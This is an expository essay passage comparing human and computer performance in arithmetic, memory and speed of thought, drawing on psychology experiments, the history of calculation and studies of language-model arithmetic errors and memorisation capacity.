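The answer is 10100, or 16 + 4 = 20. A 64-bit processor has a circuit like this for each of 64 columns. Both numbers stay in place while the circuits work, and the carry is a voltage on the wire to the next column. Most designs also have extra circuits that work out several carries at once, so the columns on the left don't have to wait for those on the right.

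Suppose someone hears the numbers 4,786 and 2,947 and has to add them without paper. The first column gives 6 + 7 = 13, so they must remember the 3, the carried 1 and the six digits they haven't used yet, which makes eight things in all. The second column gives 8 + 4 + 1 = 13, the third 7 + 9 + 1 = 17 and the last 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. They then have to reverse the digits they have collected to say the answer, 7,733. This nearly fills working memory or exceeds it. It's easier to add 3,000 to the first number and subtract 53, but they have to notice that shortcut.

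Multiplication is much harder. Two four-digit numbers require 16 single-digit multiplications, and the partial results have to be remembered until they can be added. Many people trained in mental calculation imagine moving the beads of an abacus, which lets them treat a whole column as one item. Shukla told Guinness World Records that he can't say what happens in his head because it's too fast for him to think about.

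### How small errors add up

If each step of a calculation goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody catches the mistakes, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

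Adding Shukla's 100 numbers takes about 400 additions of single digits. To get the total right even half the time, he has to make fewer than about one mistake in 570 additions. If a person does one operation every ten seconds, a trajectory that takes 20 hours to calculate involves 7,200 operations, and a 90% chance of getting them all right requires an error rate below 1 in 68,000. People don't work that accurately without checking. They can do the calculation twice, or have two people do it separately and compare results, but this at least doubles the work.

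ENIAC's designers kept *p* low by representing numbers only by the presence or absence of electrical pulses. A slightly weak pulse still counts as a pulse, and the next circuit sends out a new one at full strength, so small faults disappear. The differential analyser represented numbers as continuous quantities, so small faults in its parts could directly change the answer.

But ENIAC wasn't very reliable at first. It had about 18,000 vacuum tubes, and Weik says that in its early years at the Army's proving ground "error-free running periods were short". The formula explains why. If each tube had a 1 in 18,000 chance of failing in a given hour, ENIAC would get through the hour without a failure only 37% of the time. Modern chips are much more reliable, but not perfect. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few faulty processor cores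 per several thousand machines, some of which got ordinary calculations wrong without any warning.

### How calculation lost its prestige

In the eighteenth century, many philosophers considered calculation close to reasoning, and people admired great calculators for their minds. The historian Lorraine Daston's *Enlightenment Calculations* (1994) traces how this changed around 1800, when calculation became a job for low-paid workers.

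The most famous example is the set of tables Gaspard de Prony produced for the French government in the 1790s. France was introducing metric units and wanted new logarithmic and trigonometric tables to go with them. De Prony had read Adam Smith's account of the division of labour in a pin factory and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second small group worked out the starting values, and several dozen workers did the rest by adding and subtracting.

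A table of squares shows how the third group could do this. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and these differences always go up by 2. So the next difference is 9, and the next square is 16 + 9 = 25. Someone who has never heard of squaring can continue the table indefinitely. De Prony's functions were harder, but the same method worked over short stretches to the accuracy he wanted. Charles Babbage, who cited the project when he was designing his own calculating machines, reported that nine-tenths of these workers knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction. They also tended to make fewer mistakes than people who knew more.

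People still did this kind of work in the 1940s, when "computer" usually meant a person employed to do calculations. Six women who had calculated trajectories for the Army became ENIAC's first programmers. Their task changed from doing the sums to deciding which sums the machine should do and in what order. Calculation still had some prestige, and newspapers and magazines called ENIAC a "Giant Brain".

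People had reasons to stop treating calculation as a sign of intelligence besides the fact that machines could do it. On Daston's account, its prestige fell decades before anyone could buy a reliable calculating machine. De Prony's workers had already shown that people could calculate accurately while understanding very little of what they were calculating. Calculation therefore doesn't fit the common accusation that critics of AI move the goalposts by dismissing an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it.

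In the 1890s Alfred Binet, the psychologist who later devised the first modern intelligence test, compared two celebrated stage calculators with cashiers from a Paris department store. The best cashier multiplied small numbers faster than either performer. Apparently, years of practice could improve this skill as much as a rare talent could.

So the downgrading was mostly a correction. Skill at arithmetic is still informative about people. Intelligence tests include arithmetic, and a child who is unusually good at sums is probably above average at other things too. It is a mistake to make the same inference about a calculator, because it doesn't belong to the population in which those abilities go together.

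If mental arithmetic counts towards a person's intelligence, a machine should get some credit for arithmetic too. Some people avoid this by changing the standard and denying that calculation is a mental ability at all. It is more reasonable to give arithmetic a small weight in a weighted index, which doesn't change the calculator's score on it. The history supports a small weight, but we can't determine from it how small the weight should be.

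### Language models that get sums wrong

A language model can get a sum wrong even though it runs on chips that add almost perfectly, because the chips are calculating which token should come next, not the sum itself. Tokens are the short pieces into which the model breaks text, such as a word or a group of digits. Even a small model needs roughly a billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. If all of them are correct, the token can still be a 7 where the sum needs an 8.

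In February 2026, researchers at Google tested how well leading models from the previous year could add two random numbers of up to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026, *AI-rithmetic*). They told the models to "write just the answer", and only one, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, could run code. All the others became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most made a noticeable number of mistakes by 20 digits. The paper doesn't report how much hidden reasoning the models could do before answering.

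Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5:

- *Carrying errors* happened when a column added up to exactly 9 or 10. In 10 + 19, for instance, the last column comes to 9, but a model might carry anyway and start its answer with a 3.
- *Alignment errors* came from shifting one of the numbers sideways. The sum 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but moving the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006.

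Most of Claude's mistakes were carrying errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the numbers. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits and other lengths leave a shorter token at the end. The carrying errors roughly followed the formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of columns that add up to 9 or 10. About a fifth of columns do, so a 75-digit sum has around 15 columns where a model could make a carrying error.

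In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such errors inside Qwen3-4B, a small model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model seems to represent the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the ones add up to 11 and the tens to 14, so the carry into the hundreds before rounding is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to the correct carry of 1. A little noise does no harm here, but it can easily change the carry when the value is near a whole number, such as 0.99 or 1.01, and the errors clustered around such values. This would also explain why columns that add up to 9 or 10 are so risky. In this respect the model is more like the analog differential analyser than the digital ENIAC, even though it runs on digital chips.

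Models fail differently at multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several small models nearly 17,000 products to answer directly, and the noisy-carry account didn't fit the results. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Someone estimating a product might make errors of that size, but mistyping a digit on a calculator can easily cause a much larger one.

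Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small models from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers, without tools or written steps at test time. With ordinary training on questions and answers, the models got fewer than 1% of the products right. They learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the ones in the middle. The fourth digit from the right, for example, depends on ten of the 16 single-digit multiplications, so the model has to keep track of many partial results. Making the model larger, with 12 layers instead of two, didn't help.

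The same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy with a different kind of training. The examples at first included every intermediate step, and the researchers removed more steps in each round until only the question and answer were left. They found that the trained model's first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the results needed for each digit of the answer. The ordinary model had not learned to do this. In another version, the researchers also trained the model to predict the running total at each digit, which gave 99% accuracy. These tiny models only multiplied, so they may not show exactly how a large model fails, but they do show that the right training can fix a problem that extra layers don't.

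Large models can get around the problem by writing out their steps, as people do on paper. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested Gemini 3 with minimal and extended reasoning on number tasks, including arithmetic, comparing sizes and converting fractions. On longer numbers, extended reasoning raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% but used 21 times as many tokens. On shorter numbers, it lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%.

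*LLM Mental Math*, by the GitHub user sanand0 (2025), is an informal test in which each model attempts seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. In the 2025 run, the models could write out their steps, and some used shortcuts such as treating 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766. It is unclear from the write-up whether the 2026 models could also run code, so some of the perfect scores may have relied on it.

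In May 2025 no model had been marked right on the hardest multiplication, but the answer key was wrong. The correct answer has 18 digits, and sanand0 had calculated it in JavaScript, which rounds ordinary numbers to about 16 digits without warning. Computer arithmetic is exact only up to the number of digits that its designers or programmers have allowed for.

A larger test in October 2026 found that the best models were very accurate when they could reason in writing. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten models 220 problems, consisting of sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of 2 to 20 digits. The paper doesn't mention whether these models had tools. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right and failed only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Most of Gemini's failures came from running out of space to write, but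 the other two models gave wrong answers that looked like their right ones.

GPT-6.1 Sol made its three mistakes on 40 sums with about 26,000 columns in total. If each wrong answer came from a single slip, that is about one slip in 9,000 columns, which is probably better than most people would manage with a pencil. At that rate it would get only about a third of 10,000-digit sums right, and almost no 100,000-digit ones. Any laptop can add numbers of either length exactly in a fraction of a second.

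Mohsenvand's own system shows how a language model can solve arithmetic problems of any length exactly. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, which got at most 23 of the 220 problems right without help. After extra training, the model receives only three squares of a worksheet at a time, such as two digits and a carry, and ordinary software moves it from column to column. Only 2,446 different inputs are possible, so Mohsenvand could check them all. If the model is right on every one, and the software follows the usual pencil-and-paper methods correctly, every answer must be right. The system got all 220 problems right. The restriction makes the model work like a chain of adders, without a growing record of earlier steps that could cause errors. Each step takes about a tenth of a second on a laptop, slightly slower than Shukla.

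These results also bear on whether tasks form a cumulative scale. Nearly everyone who can prove a new theorem can add two long numbers with pencil and paper. Language models have proved theorems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, yet some of these models still forget to carry a digit when adding. By late 2026 the best models made this mistake only in sums so long that people would often make mistakes too, so the contrast with humans is weaker than it was a year earlier. Models are still less reliable than calculators, unless they can use one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it added far more accurately than the other models Bie and colleagues tested, but it sometimes didn't run any, or copied the answer down wrongly.

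## Memory

"Memory" covers several abilities: holding information in mind at a given moment, storing it for years, reproducing it exactly, recalling it when it is relevant, and learning new information. Someone who struggles to hold the digits of a four-digit sum in mind may still remember thousands of faces and the way to a school they left forty years ago.

Brain damage can impair one kind of memory and spare another. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could still repeat a normal string of digits and knew most of what he had learned before the operation, but he forgot new people and events within minutes. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described K.F., a patient with the reverse problem. He could reliably repeat only about two digits, but his long-term learning was roughly normal. Each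 man was better than the other at one kind of memory, so neither can be ranked above the other on memory as a whole.

### How much people can hold at once

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) discusses experiments in which people heard a list at one item per second and then repeated it. They could repeat about nine binary digits, or about five short English words from a set of 1,000. One *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so each binary digit carries 1 bit and each word about 10. People therefore recalled about 50 bits when the items were words, but only about 9 when they were binary digits.

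People remembered far more words than they could have if their memory held a fixed number of bits. Miller concluded that the limit is on the number of *chunks*, familiar units that a person can treat as one thing, and depends very little on how much information each chunk contains. Computer memory is instead limited by the number of bits. A chip with room for 50 bits holds 50 bits, whether they spell five words or are meaningless.

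People can therefore hold more by making bigger chunks. Hardly anyone can repeat 101000100111001110 after hearing it once. But someone who has learned to replace each group of three binary digits with an ordinary digit (000 is 0, 001 is 1, up to 111, which is 7) only has to remember 504716. Miller describes how Sidney Smith drilled himself on codes like this until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Miller meant seven as a rough figure. Nelson Cowan's review of later evidence, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), puts the real limit at three to five chunks.

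A student known as SF took recoding much further. In *Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (1979), Chase and Ericsson describe reading him random digits at one a second. They made the next list one digit longer if he got it right and one digit shorter if he didn't. He started with an ordinary span of seven digits, and after about 200 hours of practice over 18 months he averaged 70. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), which Chase and Ericsson wrote with Steve Faloon, reports a span of 79 after more than 230 hours.

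SF was a good long-distance runner, and he turned most groups of three or four digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. If the digits didn't make a sensible time, he usually tried an age or a date, so he remembered 893 as 89.3, the age of a very old man. Chase and Ericsson estimated that this trick alone could have taken him to 28 digits at most, or seven groups of four.

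He got past 28 digits by also deciding in advance how to arrange the groups. He put several groups of four first, then several groups of three, and combined them into larger sets, so that he could go through the places in order and recall what he had put in each. Another volunteer invented elaborate codes based on dates and times of day but never planned such an arrangement, and she got stuck at about 18 digits.

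When the researchers switched SF from digits to letters after three months, his span fell back to about six. His score on a standard test of working memory rose tenfold because he had learned to get digits into long-term memory within seconds, not because his working memory had grown. After an hour's session, he could still recall about 80% of everything he had heard. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* reports that two other young adults with average spans reached 80 and 90 digits with similar methods, although the digits for one of them had to fit historical dates that person knew.

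### Memory records

Competitors in memory contests use much the same methods. *An introduction to memory competitions, records and techniques* (Wiederhold, 2025) describes the best known, the memory palace. A competitor turns digits or playing cards into people and objects, imagines them at places along a familiar walk, and later retraces the walk to recall them. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of 52 cards fell from two minutes in 1993 to 12.74 seconds in 2018. World champions credit training rather than talent, and three of them won the title within two years of starting to compete.

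Two rival organisations keep records for the most digits memorised in an hour, one at 3,412 and the other at 4,620. The higher figure comes to about 15,300 bits, or just under two kilobytes, roughly a page of plain text. The record for reciting pi is 70,030 digits, or about 29 kilobytes, which takes thousands of hours to learn. A one-terabyte drive can hold 34 million strings of that length. A computer can also calculate the digits of pi with a short program instead of storing them.

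People also slow down as the task grows. Wiederhold fitted a curve to the records and found that the time needed increases as the amount of information raised to the power of 1.53, so twice as much information takes 2.9 times as long. He thinks this is partly because competitors have to keep reviewing the earlier material before they forget it. A computer takes about twice as long to copy a file that is twice as big.

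### How much a person stores

People can remember many pictures without memory tricks. Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed volunteers as many as 10,000 pictures, for five seconds each, over several days. He then gave them pairs of one old and one new picture, and they picked the old one 83% of the time. A guess would be right half the time, so if the volunteers remembered a share *r* of the pictures and guessed on the rest, *r* + (1 − *r*)/2 = 0.83, which makes *r* 0.66, or about 6,600 pictures.

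Volunteers might pass such a test by remembering only roughly what each picture showed. To check this, Timothy Brady and colleagues (2008) showed people 2,500 objects for three seconds each, then varied how closely the new picture in each pair resembled the old one. People were right 92% of the time when the new picture showed a different kind of object, 88% when it showed another example of the same kind, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different state or position. This test measures only recognition, which is much easier than recall, and probably none of the volunteers could have listed even half of the objects.

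Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) remark that there have been few attempts to measure the total capacity of human memory, most of them computational. The results differ enormously. In 1986 Thomas Landauer used tests that included reading and picture recognition to estimate how fast people take in information that they later remember. The rate was about 2 bits a second at most. After allowing for forgetting, he estimated that a person accumulates roughly a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime.

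Thomas Bartol and colleagues (2015) measured synapses, the connections between nerve cells, in a tiny piece of rat brain. Some pairs of synapses joined the same two cells and so had presumably undergone the same activity. The two synapses in each pair were so close in size that the researchers thought synapses could have about 26 distinguishable strengths. A synapse with 26 possible strengths can store log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. If a human brain has 100 trillion synapses like these, they could hold about 470 trillion bits.

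| | Bits |
|---|---|
| 4,620 digits memorised in an hour | 15,300 |
| 70,030 digits of pi | 233,000 |
| Landauer's estimate for a lifetime | 1 billion |
| One-terabyte drive | 8 trillion |
| 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each | 470 trillion |

The last estimate is 470,000 times Landauer's because the two measure different things. Landauer estimated how much people could show on a test that they remembered. The synapse figure is an estimate of how many different states the brain could be in, whether or not anyone can retrieve information from them. Many synapses are used for seeing or walking, and the brain may use many of them to hold one memory. A terabyte drive holds far more than a person by Landauer's estimate and far less by the synapse estimate. Landauer's is the better figure to compare with a drive, because a drive's capacity is also what a user can retrieve, but his tests covered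 only some of what people know and would have missed most of what it takes to ride a bicycle.

### Why computers recall things exactly

A computer's memory consists of numbered cells that usually hold eight bits each. To store something, the processor sends the cell's number, called its *address*, along one set of wires and the contents along another, and circuits open only that cell. To get the contents back, the processor sends the same address. A 40-bit address can distinguish about a trillion cells. A lookup takes around a ten-millionth of a second even if the memory is full, and storing something in one cell doesn't change the others.

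The contents of a computer's memory stay exact because each bit is either 0 or 1. In an ordinary memory chip, the charge that represents a bit leaks away, but circuits read it many times a second and write it back at full strength, much as ENIAC's circuits renewed weak pulses. Copying also writes each bit at full strength, so a copy made through a thousand generations can be as good as the original.

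A bit still flips occasionally. In 1950 Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a way to find the wrong bit and flip it back. To protect the four bits 1011, a computer puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a row of seven. It then sets the bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of three overlapping groups contains an even number of 1s. The row becomes 0110011. Suppose the bit in position 6 later flips:

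| Group | Positions | Bits as stored | Bits after the flip | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | Even |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | Odd |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Odd |

Groups 2 and 4 are now odd, so the error is at position 2 + 4 = 6. The method fails only if two or more of the seven bits flip between checks. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, that happens about once in 48 billion checks. Without protection, at least one of the four original bits would be wrong about once in 250,000 checks.

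A computer recalls data exactly because it stores extra bits and checks often for errors, and its owner can buy more of this protection. Whole drives still fail, so people keep backups.

Addresses also have a drawback, since they only help when an item's location is already known. Unless a programmer has set up an index, a computer given a description such as "the picture of the dog on the beach" has to search through everything.

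### What people do instead

People can recall a whole memory from part of it. A few notes bring back a song, and half a face is often enough to recall a name. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield showed how a network of simple units could do this. Storing a pattern slightly changes the connections between all the units. If the network then starts from a damaged version of the pattern, each unit repeatedly adjusts to the others until the whole pattern returns.

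But because all the patterns in a Hopfield network share the same connections, they interfere with one another. The network can store only about 0.14 random patterns per unit, or 140 patterns with 1,000 units, before recall breaks down. The brain is much more complicated, but it probably faces a similar trade-off between recalling memories from partial cues and keeping them separate.

People also rebuild much of what they recall. Miller suggested that a witness puts an event into words, remembers the words, and later fills in details that fit them. He cited a 1932 experiment in which Leonard Carmichael and colleagues showed people the same simple figures but gave them different names. For instance, they called two circles joined by a line "eyeglasses" for some people and a "dumbbell" for others. When people drew the figures from memory, they often made them look more like the object named.

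Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995) produced false memories using only lists of words. A list might contain *bed*, *rest*, *tired*, *dream* and other words related to sleep, but not *sleep* itself. People falsely recalled the missing word 40% of the time in the first experiment and 55% in the second, and many were sure they had heard it.

A single word in a question can also change what people remember. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash. They asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and asked others the same question with "smashed into" instead of "hit". A week later they asked whether there had been any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of 50 in the "hit" group.

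Questions about an event can add false details, such as broken glass, to a person's memory of it, which doesn't happen to a computer file. But people usually need the meaning of what they heard, not the exact words. Jacqueline Sachs (1967) found that after less than half a minute of further listening, people rarely noticed if she changed only the wording of an earlier sentence, but usually noticed if she changed its meaning. This kind of memory works quite well for stories but badly for phone numbers, which have to be remembered exactly.

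### The two memories of a language model

A language model has two kinds of memory. One is its *parameters*, or weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. The other is the text it is processing, which includes the user's question, any documents and the model's own answer so far.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model's parameters can store. They trained small models, mostly with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random strings, which have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The better a model predicts the strings, the fewer bits it takes to encode them using the model, and the researchers counted the bits saved as memorised. As they added more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

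Each parameter took up 16 bits of storage. Doubling this to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held nothing the researchers could recover. The far larger gap between Landauer's estimate and the synapse estimate may have a similar cause.

Other methods give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per parameter for facts that each appeared 1,000 times in a model's training, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in another set-up. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks, according to *Physics of Language Models*. It is also 14 times Landauer's figure for a person, and both figures count what the learner can show it remembers. Even so, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites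 an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database.

A model's capacity is tiny compared with its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store one bit per 520 tokens, so it can't keep a copy of that text. When the researchers trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then increasingly stored general patterns that helped with many passages. Such a model has to rebuild much of what it recalls, as people do, and it makes similar mistakes, such as giving a believable title for a book that doesn't exist.

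A language model has access to every word of the text in its context window. By 2026 several models could take in a million tokens, or around 750,000 English words. People can hold three to five chunks of information in working memory.

Finding the right piece of that text is harder. For each token it writes, the model gives every earlier token a relevance score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one token has the answer and scores 10 points more than *n* equally irrelevant ones, its weight is

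e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + *n*).

Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the right token gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 others but only 2% among a million. Real models make many such comparisons in parallel and can learn larger score gaps. But the competition grows with the length of the text, somewhat as it does in Hopfield's network.

Finding a fact in a long text is especially hard for language models when the question shares no words with the answer. Ali Modarressi and colleagues (2025) asked models which character had been to Dresden when the text mentioned only that someone lived next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% with short texts to 70% at 32,000 tokens. Newer models are much better at finding things in long texts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test that hides eight very similar requests in a million tokens and asks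 for the reply to one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the previous autumn, scored 18.5%. A text search on a laptop would find all eight requests almost instantly if the user knew what to type.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) compares people and models on a game that psychologists use to test working memory. The player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record. The best models did as well as people on text versions of the game, but some models scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the pictures that gave no new information. The models had trouble using information they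 had been given, whereas people mostly had trouble remembering where they had looked.

### Learning that lasts

A conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model starts the next one from the same point unless a developer or a program supplies a record of what happened. Molaison was in a similar position. He had his old knowledge and could follow a conversation, but he couldn't add to what he knew about the world. He did get better with practice at drawing while looking in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. One proposed score for AGI counts the lasting storage of new information as a separate ability.

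Many AI products deal with this by saving notes and giving the relevant ones back to the model later. Notes work well for facts, such as a user's allergies, but less well for skills. After six months in a job, people are usually better at it in ways they couldn't write down, and a new colleague who read all their notes would still need practice.

The alternative is to keep training the model, but new training can damage what it already knows. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. As it learned to add 2, it quickly lost the ability to add 1. Developers can limit such losses by mixing old examples with new ones, which makes learning slower and more expensive. Models also need far more repetition than people do to learn facts this way. *Physics of Language Models* got its 2 bits per parameter by showing each fact 1,000 times,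 whereas the people in Brady's study saw each object once, for three seconds. A model can use a fact that appears only once in the text it is processing, but it loses the fact when that text is gone.

Machines have one large advantage over people in learning. Once a model has learned something, its developers can copy its parameters exactly to thousands of other computers, whereas each person has to learn long division separately.

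### Whether storage is an intellectual ability

A phone directory contains more numbers than anyone could learn, but nobody considers it intelligent. People tend to take a good memory as a sign of intelligence in one another, though, and they have some reason to, because memory scores correlate with scores on other mental tests.

People remember more of what they understand. In 1972 John Bransford and Marcia Johnson read volunteers a vague passage about sorting things into piles and not doing too many at once. Those told beforehand that it was about washing clothes recalled an average of 5.8 of its 18 ideas, while those never told the topic recalled 2.8. So if someone can retell a difficult lecture, they probably followed it. A recording is more accurate, but making one doesn't require understanding, since a recorder would capture nonsense just as accurately.

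An index of intelligence can therefore reasonably give little weight to exact storage, and more to recognizing when something stored is relevant and to learning from experience. People looked down on mere storage, as they did on calculation, long before computers were good at it. In the sixteenth century, Montaigne advised parents to choose a tutor whose head was well made rather than well filled.

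In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that information stored outside the brain can be part of a person's memory. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, just as another person would recall it. They considered the notebook part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, uses it easily and trusts it.

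Critics reply that a notebook doesn't work like memory. If Otto hears that the museum has moved, he has to find and correct every entry that depends on the old address, while someone with a healthy memory would often make such changes without trying. People don't always manage this either, so the difference may be one of degree. If Clark and Chalmers are right, much of a computer's lead in storage disappears when its human competitor has a phone, but that person still has to realise there is something worth looking up.

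## Reaction time and speed of thought

Looking up an address takes several seconds, and even the simplest response to a signal takes about a quarter of a second. Suppose someone rests a finger on a key and presses it as soon as a light comes on. Typical times for each stage, in milliseconds, are:

| Stage | Time | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in the retina turn the light into nerve impulses | 40 | 40 |
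| The impulses reach the visual cortex at the back of the head | 20 | 60 |
| The brain registers the light and starts the movement | 110 | 170 |
| Impulses travel from the motor cortex to the finger muscles | 20 | 190 |
| The muscles build up force and the finger presses the key | 50 | 240 |

Researchers can time both ends of this chain fairly directly. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the visual cortex's response to a flash, and a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes a hand muscle twitch about 20 milliseconds later, which fits impulses travelling roughly a metre at 50 or 60 metres a second. Subtracting the times for both ends from the total reaction time gives the time for the middle stage.

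The middle stage takes longer when the person has to make a choice. In 1952 William Hick found that reaction time rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of options. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes this result as a constant rate of gaining information, which Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put at about 5 bits a second. At that rate, each doubling of the options adds one bit, or about a fifth of a second, so someone with eight lights and eight keys should take about 0.4 seconds longer than someone with two of each.

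### Neurons and transistors

A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. A transistor in a modern chip can switch in a few trillionths of a second, hundreds of millions of times as fast. Signals in computers travel at around 100 million metres a second, according to *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020), which is about two million times as fast as the nerve impulses that travel to a person's finger. A 4-gigahertz processor completes nearly a billion cycles in the time a person takes to react and press a key.

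These ratios greatly overstate the difference between a brain and a computer, because they compare single parts. A brain has about 86 billion neurons that can all work at once. *Artificial Stupidity* cites an estimate by Bostrom that the brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations a second. The H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ a second on the low-precision numbers that AI models use, so by that estimate it could be up to a hundred times slower than a brain. Other estimates for the brain are much lower, and a synapse passing on a signal isn't really the same operation as a multiplication, but any lead the chip has is far smaller than a hundred million to one.

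The brain also reacts using few steps in a row. If each neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to the ones before it, a person who presses a key after 240 milliseconds can't have used a chain of much more than 100 neurons. Large AI models use far longer chains to write an answer. In a language model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, each layer needs the output of the one before. To write one token, the chip has to read all the parameters from memory, which is 70 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so each token takes at least 21 milliseconds, about as long as an impulse takes to get from the brain to the finger. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes at least 21 seconds and uses 80,000 layers one after another.

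More hardware can speed up the sequence of steps or do more in parallel, a distinction Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) draw in *From AGI to ASI*. Developers can shorten the wait for each token by splitting a model across many chips. They can also serve many users with each reading of the parameters, which produces far more text in total but doesn't get anyone an answer sooner.

### Ten bits a second

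Zheng and Meister tried to measure the speed of human behaviour as a whole. They asked how many bits it takes to specify what a person did, out of everything the person might have done, and divided by the time taken. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second. A keyboard has enough keys for each letter to carry about 5 bits, but English is so predictable that a letter carries only about 1. The typist's rate is therefore

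2 words a second × 5 letters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

Expert typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply if they have to type random letters.

People seem to process information slowly even when they don't have to move their fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. The record for memorising a pack of cards works out to 17.7 bits a second, and professional play at the video game StarCraft to about 10. Zheng and Meister contrast these rates with the eye, whose 6 million cone cells can each transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in all. People act on roughly one bit in every 100 million that their senses could supply.

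Ten bits per second is only a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. It lists 39 for speaking and 13 for listening to English, although a listener presumably takes in most of what a speaker says. The two figures differ because they rely on different estimates of how predictable language is.

The result also depends on whether one measures the information a person takes in or the information they give out. When Aaryan Shukla set his record for adding 100 four-digit numbers, he had to read about 1,300 bits, or 42 a second. But his answer was one of at most 900,000 possible totals, so it contained less than 20 bits, or about 0.6 a second.

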